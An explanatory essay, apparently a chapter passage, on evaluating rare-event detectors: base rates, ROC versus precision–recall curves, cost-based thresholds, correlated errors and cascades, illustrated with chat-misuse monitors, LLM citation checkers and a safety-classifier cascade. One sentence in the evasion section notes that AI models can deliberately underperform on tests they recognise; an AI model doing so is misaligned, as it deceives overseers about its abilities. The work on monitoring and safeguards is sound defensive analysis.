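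If a team checks no unflagged conversations and assumes they are all harmless, the detector's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Waiting for complaints helps only a little, because many misses never lead to a complaint. Screening trials have a similar problem when some missed cancers never come to light. In the model in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, these hidden misses make the sensitivity of a single test look 14% higher than it is.

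### How much error rates change with prevalence

Each of these effects can make error rates differ between places with different base rates. In *Sensitivity and specificity do vary with disease prevalence*, Leeflang, Bossuyt and Irwig separated the reasons into real differences between patients and artefacts of study design. Leeflang and other colleagues later measured the changes in 23 meta-analyses, each pooling studies of one medical test. Usher-Smith and colleagues report that sensitivity or specificity changed significantly with prevalence in about a third of them. Overall, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. The largest changes in either rate reached 40 percentage points.

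Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, repeated the analysis on 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds of a positive result in an ill patient were 1.47 times as high, and the odds of a negative result in a healthy one were 0.47 times as high. At these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity at high prevalence, so its false-positive rate would double.

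A buyer who applies error rates from a high-prevalence study to a rarer target may therefore be slightly too pessimistic. In this example, the high-prevalence rates give a PPV of 8% at a prevalence of 1%, while the low-prevalence rates give 14%, so most positive results are false either way. Error rates from tests on hand-picked severe cases and healthy controls have the opposite effect and make the buyer too optimistic. Murad and colleagues excluded studies that had recruited ill and healthy patients separately, so their findings don't cover such tests. They think error rates vary with prevalence because of other differences that accompany it, such as how severe the disease is, rather than because of prevalence itself.

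### When the error rates should stay the same

The precision formula works in a new place under label shift, which means that only the proportions of the two classes have changed. A flu outbreak comes close to this. An infected person's swab contains much the same virus whether 1% or 10% of the town is infected, so a swab test should keep its error rates. A doctor only has to put the new base rate into the formula.

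The formula fails when the features a detector examines cause the outcome. Suppose a clinic flags every smoker as likely to develop heart disease within ten years, and in every town 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers do develop it. The next table compares two towns with different proportions of smokers.

| | 10% of people smoke | 50% of people smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heart disease | 3.8% | 11% |
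| Sensitivity | 53% | 91% |
| False-positive rate | 8.3% | 45% |
| Precision | 20% | 20% |

Here a smoker's risk is the same in both towns, so precision is too, but sensitivity and the false-positive rate differ greatly. Combining the first town's error rates with the second town's base rate would give a precision of 44%, more than double the true figure. Machine-learning researchers call this **covariate shift**, in which the mix of features changes but the probability of the outcome given the features does not.

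Many medical conditions fall between these two extremes. Diabetes, for example, is defined by a cut-off on blood sugar, which varies continuously. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated such a condition and increased its prevalence by raising the population's average level. Sensitivity rose and specificity fell, because more of the healthy people were now just below the cut-off, where small measurement errors lead to false positives. Murad and colleagues found changes in the same direction in real studies.

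A company can check whether a detector's error rates carry over to a new setting by labelling some cases from both the old setting and the new one. If confirmed positives get similar scores in both settings, and so do confirmed negatives, the old error rates still apply. If instead the share of positives at each score is the same in both, the company should keep using those shares without correcting for the base rate. If neither holds, it has to measure the error rates again.

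### Evasion and changing use

Once fraudsters and other adversaries learn which wording or payment size sets off an alarm, they avoid it, and the detector's sensitivity falls even though nobody has altered it. Test results may also be unrepresentative from the start. Kaur notes that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise as tests.

Harmless use also changes. The false-positive rate rises if, for example, a chat service adds a feature for chemistry students or a new crime series prompts thousands of questions about poisons. The next table shows how such changes affect the example detector's results on one million conversations.

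| What has changed | Share flagged | Precision | Missed misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.09% | 8.3% | 100 |
| False-positive rate doubles to 2% | 2.09% | 4.3% | 100 |
| Misuse triples | 1.27% | 21% | 300 |
| Sensitivity falls to 30% | 1.03% | 2.9% | 700 |
| Misuse triples and sensitivity falls to 30% | 1.09% | 8.3% | 2,100 |

In the last row, the detector misses 21 times as much misuse as before, but the share flagged and the precision are the same, so a company that looked only at its alarms would see no difference.

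### Checks after deployment

The share of cases flagged is the easiest figure to track, since it needs no labels and a company can calculate it every day. A sudden rise usually means that harmless use has changed or that an update has broken something. The share flagged is a poor guide to evasion, because a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 30% lowers it only from 1.09% to 1.03%, a change that ordinary variation in traffic could easily hide. If reviewers also label a random sample of alarms, they can tell whether a rise in the share flagged comes from more misuse or more false alarms.

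Only an audit of unflagged cases can reveal the change in the last row of the table. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random. If the detector is missing 100 conversations per million, they will probably find no misuse, and can then use the rule of three to put the rate of misuse among unflagged conversations below about 1 in 1,000. If it is missing 2,100 per million, they should find about six cases.

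Reviewers also miss some misuse, so the audit has to be larger. If they recognise only a share s of the misuse they read, the upper limit becomes 3/(n × s). Mohl and colleagues calculated that, to show that fewer than 5% of a benchmark's records contained a fault, they would need about 75 records with no detected fault if human reviewers caught 80% of faults, or about 120 if a scanner caught 50%.

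An audit for problems that nobody has thought of yet needs still more cases, because reviewers may not recognise a new pattern the first time they see it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that an audit will find any new type of problem that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If there could be up to ten such types, a 95% chance of finding them all requires each type to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average. With 100,000 conversations, the audit would reliably find only problems that occur in at least 1 in 5,000.

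Finally, the company should recalculate the error rates for separate groups of cases, such as languages, types of account or, for an image classifier, the race of the people pictured, because a good average can hide poor performance in one group. If 900 of the 1,000 misuse conversations are in English and the detector catches 95% of those but only 45% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 90%. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a heart test whose likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure, so a positive result was much stronger evidence of disease in the first group.

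The rule of three also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out for drug side effects, so each group needs its own sample. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each of ten languages would take 30,000 harmless conversations per language, or 300,000 in all, without a false alarm. With only 300 such conversations in a language and no false alarms, a company can show only that the rate there is below about 1%.

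## Comparing detectors and setting the alarm threshold

A company that has error rates for several detectors and an estimate of its own base rate must still choose a detector and set the score at which it raises an alarm. Both choices depend on what the company counts as a good result. Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is a poor basis for them when the target is rare.

### When a detector beats never raising an alarm

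At a base rate of 0.1%, a program that never raises an alarm is more accurate than the example detector (99.9% against 99.0%). The psychologists Meehl and Rosen discussed this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955), where they argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than relying on the base rates alone would. They complained that the literature on such tests almost never gave base rates, so readers could seldom tell whether a test met this condition.

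A program that never raises an alarm is right about every negative case and wrong about every positive one. Replacing it with a detector gains one correct decision for each true positive and loses one for each false positive. The detector therefore wins when it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above one half. Written with odds, the condition is

base rate / (1 − base rate) > false-positive rate / sensitivity

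This is the break-even point again, a base rate of about 1.1% for the example detector. Even the version with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would fail at a base rate of 0.1%, because its precision there is 47%. If most cases are positive, the detector should be compared with the rule "always raise an alarm", and its NPV must exceed one half. The liver scan met that condition in the original hospital, where its NPV was 0.67.

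Few companies would replace a detector that finds 900 of 1,000 cases of misuse with a program that finds none. The program has higher accuracy because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, and nearly all the conversations are harmless.

### Which measures move with the base rate

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate do not depend on the mix of classes. Precision does, and so does any measure built from it. A common one is the **F1 score**, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

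F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The example detector has an F1 of 0.90 at a base rate of 10% and 0.15 at a base rate of 0.1%.

A benchmark with an artificial mix of cases can still be useful if it reports rates that don't depend on the mix. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that monitor other AI systems for misbehaviour, using 1,505 pairs of one bad and one harmless response. It reports the miss rate (one minus sensitivity) and the false-positive rate, which operators can combine with their own base rate to estimate precision. Precision measured on the benchmark's evenly split data would be much higher than in most uses.

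These rates describe one threshold. A **ROC curve** ("receiver operating characteristic") shows all thresholds at once by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, both rates rise until the detector flags everything and the curve reaches the top right. Random scores give a diagonal line, and a perfect detector's curve passes through the top-left corner.

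The area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This is because the area is one minus the average false-positive rate when the threshold is set at each positive case's score in turn. At each of these thresholds, the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that score higher than that positive case.

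A **precision–recall curve** plots precision against sensitivity (recall) instead. Random scores give a flat line at the base rate, so the whole curve shifts when the base rate changes. The area under the curve, which researchers often calculate as "average precision", changes too. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of curve in two groups of cases with different prevalence.

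| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.934 | 0.934 |
| Precision at one threshold | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| Average precision | 0.918 | 0.463 |
| Average precision of random scores | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Average precision is not comparable across data sets with different base rates, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) warns in a study of a rare heart condition. On one data set, an average precision of 0.463 is nine times what random scores would achieve, while on another, 0.918 is less than twice what they would achieve.

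### The dispute over the two curves

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that ROC curves mislead readers when positives are rare. In their simulations, two detectors had the same ROC area of 0.8. One put many positives at the very top of its ranking, which Saito and Rehmsmeier call good early retrieval. The other mixed negatives in at the top but left few positives near the bottom. The next table gives both detectors' results, calculated from the simulation's score distributions for 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives.

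| Sensitivity | False-positive rate, good early retrieval | Precision | False-positive rate, poor early retrieval | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 99% | 2.6% | 28% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 44% | 16% | 24% |
| 90% | 66% | 12% | 44% | 17% |

At 10% sensitivity, one detector raises a single false alarm and the other raises 260. This difference is only a narrow gap at the left-hand edge of a ROC curve, but on a precision–recall curve it appears as a drop in precision from 99% to 28%.

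The choice of curve can also change which detector ranks higher. Saito and Rehmsmeier re-tested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate other genes. In a set of 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real, RNAmicro had the largest ROC area, 0.886 against 0.772 for MiRFinder, but MiRFinder had the larger precision–recall area, 0.106 against 0.054.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue against the common claim that the precision–recall area is the better measure whenever positives are rare. They found 424 papers that made this claim, 167 of them without citing a source. They proved that the ROC area and the precision–recall area weight mistakes differently, where a mistake is a negative case ranked just above a positive one. Correcting any such mistake raises the ROC area by the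 same amount, but it raises the precision–recall area more if the mistake is near the top of the ranking.

Suppose 100 conversations include two cases of misuse, ranked 2nd and 50th. The average precision is the mean of 1/2 and 2/50, or 0.27. It rises to 0.52 if the first case moves up one place, to the top, but stays at 0.27 if the second case moves up one place, to 49th. Either move raises the ROC area from 0.750 to 0.755.

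McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the precision–recall area and the ROC area should depend on how people will use the detector. A laboratory that can test only a few candidate drugs cares about the top of the ranking, so they recommend the precision–recall area. A cancer screening programme that must miss as few patients as possible also cares about the positives with low scores, so they recommend the ROC area. They also recommend the ROC area when the detector's use is not yet known.

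They also warn that choosing models by precision–recall area can disadvantage groups with lower base rates. In a simulation with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%, they repeatedly adjusted a model's ranking and kept whichever version had the largest precision–recall area. The ranking improved for the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the experiment, got worse for the 1% group. Selecting by ROC area improved it for both. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the difference between the base rates increased. A company whose misuse cases are mostly in English could end up with a detector that works worse in other languages if it selects by precision–recall area.

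The two papers mostly answer different questions. Saito and Rehmsmeier want readers to see how reliable a detector's alarms will be in a given population, and the precision–recall curve shows this if its data have that population's base rate. McDermott and colleagues object to using the area under that curve as a default score for choosing between models, but they accept that the curves can be useful for communication. They are right that rarity alone doesn't determine which errors matter, but it does limit which thresholds are practical. At a threshold with a 44% false-positive rate, a chat service would get about 440,000 false alarms per million conversations, and a good ROC area may come largely from thresholds like that.

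More recent guides still tend to prefer precision–recall curves. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) says that the curve may be preferable when classes are unbalanced, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) says it is often more informative, because a low false-positive rate can hide a large number of false positives. The heart study selects models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases, a reason that fits McDermott and colleagues' analysis better. It also reports the ROC area. An operator who already knows what false-positive rate is acceptable can skip both measures and compare the detectors' sensitivities at that rate.

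### Citation checkers at a realistic base rate

Language models sometimes invent references, and some academic conferences now run automatic checkers on submitted papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,526 references for testing these checkers. About 59% are "hallucinated", meaning invented or wrong in some detail such as the authors or venue. In the subset used for the next table, 54% are hallucinated, but Kim and colleagues consider about 2% realistic for a conference. The table gives each checker's sensitivity and false-positive rate, with its precision and F1 at both base rates. "DOI lookup" is a simple program that checks whether a reference's digital identifier exists.

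| Checker | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 54% | Precision at 2% | F1 at 54% | F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16.3% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15.4% | 5.9 | 87% | 10.7% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| DOI lookup | 22% | 4.3% | 5.1 | 86% | 9.4% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 10.0% | 5.0 | 86% | 9.3% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
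| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% | 0.73 | 0.05 |

On the benchmark's mix of real and hallucinated references, 71% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct, but at a base rate of 2%, only 4% are. Gemini 2.5 Flash finds far fewer hallucinated references, but at that base rate its flags are more than twice as likely to be correct.

The checkers rank in the same order by precision at both base rates, and would at any other. The odds that a flag is right are the base-rate odds multiplied by the checker's likelihood ratio. The base-rate odds are the same for every checker, so the one with the highest likelihood ratio has the highest precision. DOI lookup has the lowest false-positive rate in the table but ranks third in precision because it catches so little.

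The ranking by F1 does change with the base rate. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark's mix, but at a 2% base rate Gemini 2.5 Pro is well ahead of every other checker in the table. A buyer who picks a detector by its benchmark F1 may therefore pick the wrong one, even if every detector's error rates are exactly the same in use as on the benchmark.

The ranking by precision stays the same only while each checker's error rates stay fixed, and these checkers' error rates changed. Rewording the instructions changed the same model's false-positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. In May it would have ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro if it caught at least 69% of the hallucinated references. The ranking can also reverse when an operator moves a threshold, as it does between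 the top and bottom rows of the early-retrieval table.

The 2% base rate may be too high. Kim and colleagues cite an audit in which GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection tools, found hallucinated citations in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%) accepted by a major AI conference. The share of references that are hallucinated must be much lower, because each paper cites many works. The audit may have missed some cases, and rejected submissions may contain more, so Kim and colleagues treat the base rate as uncertain. If it were 0.1%, precision would be 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.2% for GPT-5.1. In a paper with 50 genuine references and no hallucinated ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash would falsely flag about five and GPT-5.1 about 20.

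A less precise checker can be the better choice. Out of 10,000 references, 200 of them hallucinated, Gemini 2.5 Pro finds 95 and raises 490 false alarms, while Claude Opus 4.7 finds 181 and raises about 1,510. Claude Opus 4.7 therefore catches 86 more hallucinated references and raises about 1,020 more false alarms, or about 12 for each additional catch. A conference that would rather dismiss 12 false alarms than print one more hallucinated reference should choose Claude Opus 4.7, despite its lower precision.

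Kim and colleagues also advise putting sensitivity first when misses are very harmful, and they name DeepSeek-V3.2 as one option. But by their own figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the better choice however harmful a miss is, because its sensitivity is slightly higher (91.6% against 91.1%) and its false-positive rate is much lower (16.1% against 70.2%).

### Setting the threshold by cost

The comparison of extra catches with extra false alarms leads to a general rule for single cases. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alarm is cheaper when

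(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is Meehl and Rosen's condition. If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%, and it makes sense to act on alarms that are nearly always false.

If each miss counts as 200 false alarms, the example detector's errors at a base rate of 0.1% are equivalent to 100 × 200 + 9,990, or about 30,000, false alarms per million conversations. Never raising an alarm is more accurate, but its errors are equivalent to 200,000 false alarms, almost seven times as many. Flagging every conversation would produce 999,000 false alarms.

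Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. In his example, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate, because the refusal annoys a customer. A bank that approves the payment loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if it is legitimate. The bank should then refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it exceeds 3.8%. The same detector can therefore need different thresholds for different cases.

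The rule applies to each case separately, so the overall precision does not show whether a threshold is right. The example detector's precision of 8.3% is an average over strong and weak alarms. With a cost ratio of 200, the company should lower the threshold until the weakest alarms have about a 0.5% chance of being right. Reviewers can check this by labeling a sample of cases that score just above the threshold. At a base rate of 0.1%, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point on the false-positive rate adds at least five points of sensitivity. Five is the odds against misuse (999 to 1) divided by the cost ratio. At a base rate of 0.01%, the figure would be about 50, so the same company would need a much higher score threshold, although it would still act at a probability of 0.5%.

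### Setting the threshold by review capacity

The cost rule assumes that someone can review every alarm. Often the number of reviewers is fixed, and they must find as many positives as possible with a limited number of checks. The next table compares two of the citation checkers on 10,000 references at a base rate of 2%, assuming reviewers read the flagged references in random order until they run out of time.

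| References the reviewers can check | Hallucinated references found with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Found with Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 107 |
| 1,690 | 95 | 181 |

If reviewers check fewer than about 890 flags, they find more true positives with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more precise checker. Beyond that, they have run out of its flags and find more with the more sensitive checker.

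If the detector produces scores, the reviewers should start with the highest and work down, so the number of conversations they can read determines the threshold. Suppose a team can read 2,000 of every million conversations. If the team picks them at random from the example detector's 10,890 alarms, it will find about 165 cases of misuse. The stricter detector from earlier catches 45% of the misuse but raises 1,449 alarms, so the team can read them all and find 450 cases.

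When review capacity is fixed, the cost ratio matters less for choosing the threshold, but the team can still use it to check whether the capacity is large enough. Suppose the last alarms the team has time for each have a 5% chance of being misuse, and the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.5%. The next thousand alarms would contain somewhat fewer than 50 cases of misuse, so hiring more reviewers may be worthwhile. If the last alarms have only a 0.1% chance, the team is reading too many.

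Researchers sometimes fix the number of alarms for convenience instead. *VAE-Inf* (2026) tests a fraud detector by flagging the top 0.17% of card payments because 0.17% of the payments in the data are fraudulent. When a detector flags exactly as many cases as there are positives, precision, sensitivity and F1 are all equal, since each is the number of true positives divided by the same total. This makes comparison easy, but the cutoff doesn't account for the cost of errors or how many payments a bank's staff can check.

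### Scores from models trained on balanced data

The cost rule requires a real probability, which many detectors do not supply. Developers often train a model on equal numbers of positive and negative examples because positives are too rare in ordinary data. The model's scores then reflect a base rate of 50%.

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Let b be the base rate in the training data and b′ the true one. If the model's probabilities are right for the training data, the odds it gives a case equal the likelihood ratio of the evidence times b / (1 − b). In the real population, the same evidence should multiply b′ / (1 − b′). Dividing one equation by the other removes the likelihood ratio:

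true odds = model's odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

With balanced training data, b / (1 − b) is 1, so the correction multiplies the model's odds by the true base-rate odds. At a true base rate of 0.1%, a score of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%, as in the earlier label-shift example.

| Score from a model trained on balanced data | True probability at a base rate of 1% | True probability at a base rate of 0.1% |
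|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% |

Elkan proved an equivalent formula, which holds only under label shift. The company also needs an estimate of the true base rate, because the corrected odds are proportional to the base-rate odds.

The correction never changes which of two cases scores higher, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged, but it matters a great deal for the threshold. With a cost ratio of 200 and a base rate of 0.1%, the company should act above a true probability of 0.5%, which corresponds to a score of 0.83 on the balanced scale. If it kept the usual cutoff of 0.5, it would act on cases with a true probability as low as 0.1%. If it applied the 0.5% threshold to the uncorrected scores, it would flag almost everything.

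Small errors in high scores become large after the correction. If a model outputs 0.999 when it should output 0.99, the corrected probability is 50% instead of 9%. Elkan notes that some models, such as naive Bayes classifiers, give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1 but still tend to rank cases in the right order. For these models, he recommends finding the threshold by experiment.

Developers can also account for the costs by changing the mix of training examples. Elkan showed that multiplying the number of negative examples by C_FP / C_FN makes the usual cutoff of 0.5 equivalent to the cost threshold. With a cost ratio of 200, developers would keep one harmless example in 200. But Elkan advised against relying on this method because changing the mix had little effect on the standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods of the time. He recommended training on the original data and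 calculating the decisions from the model's probabilities.

### Training with the natural mix

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) adapted a language model to flag unsafe prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, which they describe as the natural mix. They trained another on 2,336 prompts, half of them unsafe. They tested both on 665 prompts, 133 of them unsafe.

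| | Natural mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught | 125 of 133 | 128 of 133 |
| Safe prompts wrongly flagged | 1 of 532 | 5 of 532 |
| Precision on the test set | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | 0.970 | 0.950 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that training on the natural mix of safe and unsafe prompts helps control false positives. Elkan's formula predicts much the same pattern even if the two models rank prompts equally well. Balanced training raises every score, so at the same cutoff the model catches more unsafe prompts and flags more safe ones. The model trained on the natural mix had a larger area under the precision–recall curve, which suggests that it also ranked prompts slightly better, but it had seven times as many training examples. A fairer test would train both models on the same number of prompts and correct the balanced model's scores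 before comparing the two.

The difference in false positives is also only four prompts. One false positive in 532 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the precision of the version trained on the natural mix could therefore be anywhere from 8% to 95%.

The "natural" mix is partly artificial as well. A language model wrote 633 of the 1,302 unsafe prompts in the collection, and most of the others came from an online discussion board. Among 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot, automatic screening and human annotators found 48 unsafe ones, or 0.23%. The annotators read only the 930 prompts that the screening had selected, so the true share may be higher. If it is close to 0.23%, unsafe prompts were about 30 times too common in the "natural" mix, and the scores of the version trained on it need correcting too.

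## Adding a second check

Moving a detector's threshold trades misses for false alarms. A company can often get a better trade by running a second check on the cases the first one flags. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

### Two checks with independent errors

In a million conversations, the example detector raises 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Suppose the company runs a second check of equal quality on the flagged conversations and acts only if that check flags them too. If the two checks' errors are independent, the second one flags 90% of the 900 and 1% of the 9,990, leaving 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Precision rises from 8.3% to 89%, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 81%. In the odds form, each alarm multiplies the odds of misuse by 90, so two alarms turn odds of 1 to 999 into about 8 to 1.

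The company could instead run both checks on everything and act when either raises an alarm. That rule finds more misuse but has lower precision than the detector alone.

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 900 | 9,990 | 90% | 8.3% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 810 | 100 | 81% | 89% |
| Both must flag, second check repeats 10% of the false alarms | 810 | 999 | 81% | 45% |
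| Both must flag, second check repeats half of the false alarms | 810 | 4,995 | 81% | 14% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 990 | 19,880 | 99% | 4.7% |

### When the checks share errors

If a novelist's question about poisons sets off a false alarm in one check, it will probably set off another in a second check that reads the same words. When the second check repeats half of the detector's false alarms, precision reaches only 14%. If it repeated 90% of them, it would remove true and false alarms in the same proportion, so precision would stay at 8.3% and the company would lose 90 true alarms.

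The second check's advertised false-positive rate of 1% is an average over all harmless conversations. Precision depends on its rate among the harmless conversations that the detector has already flagged, and that rate may be far higher. If both checks have a false-positive rate f and their false alarms have a correlation r, the second check repeats a share f + r × (1 − f) of the first one's false alarms. With f at 1%, a correlation of only 0.05 raises that share from 1% to 6%, and precision drops from 89% to 58%.

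Shared misses do less harm when both checks must flag a case. If the second check flagged all 900 cases that the detector found, sensitivity would stay at 90%. When a flag from either check is enough, shared misses are the main problem, because the second check finds few cases that the detector missed.

### How to test for shared errors

The simplest way to test whether the errors are independent is to run the second check on detector alarms that reviewers have already judged to be false. If the errors are independent, it should flag about three out of 300. If it flags 150, it shares half of the detector's errors. The company should also run it on some of the detector's true alarms, because the second alarm's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags true alarms divided by the rate at which it flags false ones. If those rates are 90% and 50%, the ratio is 1.8, instead of the 90 expected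 with independent errors.

With more than two checks, the average correlation between their errors gives a useful summary. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes among k judges with an average error correlation r is

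k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected of independent judges. Majority voting scored 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%, and in two other data sets the best single judge beat the panel.

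This correlation combines every kind of error. When the target is rare, a company should calculate it separately for harmless cases, because a few false alarms shared by both checks can outnumber all the true alarms.

Another measure, used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It suits multiple-choice questions but not yes-or-no detectors, because two of them always agree when both are wrong.

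Agreement between checks is weak evidence that either is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that contradictions among models' answers can put a lower limit on their shared error without any labels. But models that consistently make the same mistake produce no contradictions, so their shared error can exceed an upper limit based on agreement. A company still needs some cases whose true class it knows.

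### Choosing checks that fail differently

Buying the second check from another vendor helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models' errors are more alike when they share a developer or a base architecture. It also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so two leading models from rival companies may still make many of the same errors.

A different design doesn't guarantee different errors either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared classifiers that output only probabilities with language models that explain their verdicts. Both kinds graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already graded. On the most confident errors of one classifier, Jev, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated the error, compared with about 50% if errors were independent. Sending the classifiers'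 uncertain cases to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may come from a common grading convention, since Jev and the language models gave lower grades than people did on most panels.

Two checks are less likely to be wrong about the same cases if they use different evidence. If a payment's size and timing set off an alarm, a bank could call the customer. If a conversation's wording sets off an alarm, a chat service could look at the account's history.

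### Screening only a higher-risk group

A company can also raise precision by running the detector only where misuse is more common. Suppose 10% of the million conversations are about biology or chemistry, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 misuse cases. The base rate in this group is 0.8%. The detector flags 720 of the 800 cases and 992 of the 99,200 harmless conversations, so its precision is 42%.

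Screening only the group leaves the 200 cases outside it unexamined. The detector also misses 80 inside the group, so 280 are missed in total, compared with 100 when it screens everything. All the false alarms fall on harmless users in the group. If people intent on misuse learn how the group is defined, more of them may stay outside it, and the company will not notice unless it also checks a random sample from outside the group.

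Choosing a group to screen is itself a first check, here with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 10%, so errors it shares with the detector can reduce precision too. Harmless questions about toxins look more like misuse than recipes do, so the detector may wrongly flag them more often. If it flags 5% of the group's harmless conversations instead of 1%, precision is 13%. If all 9,990 of its false alarms come from this group, precision is 6.7%, lower than when the detector screens every conversation.

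### A cheap check before a costly one

A strong classifier may take too much compute to run on every case. A **cascade** runs a lightweight classifier on everything and sends only the cases it flags to the strong one. The lightweight classifier's threshold can be low because its flags lead to another check, not a refusal.

Suppose the cheap classifier flags 99% of misuse and 5% of harmless conversations. It passes on 990 misuse cases and 49,950 harmless conversations, about 5% of the traffic. If the strong classifier has the example detector's error rates and its errors are independent of the cheap one's, it flags 891 of the misuse cases and about 500 of the harmless conversations. Precision is 64%, and the company misses nine of the 900 cases it would have found by running the strong classifier on everything. If the errors are fully shared, the strong classifier receives all 9,990 harmless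 conversations that it would wrongly flag. The cascade then saves money but leaves precision near 8%.

Anthropic uses a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The last starts with a **probe**, a very small classifier that reads the numbers the chat model computes internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model already produces those numbers. The right-hand column counts the serious weaknesses that testers found when they tried to get past the safeguards.

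| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Share of real queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 28% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

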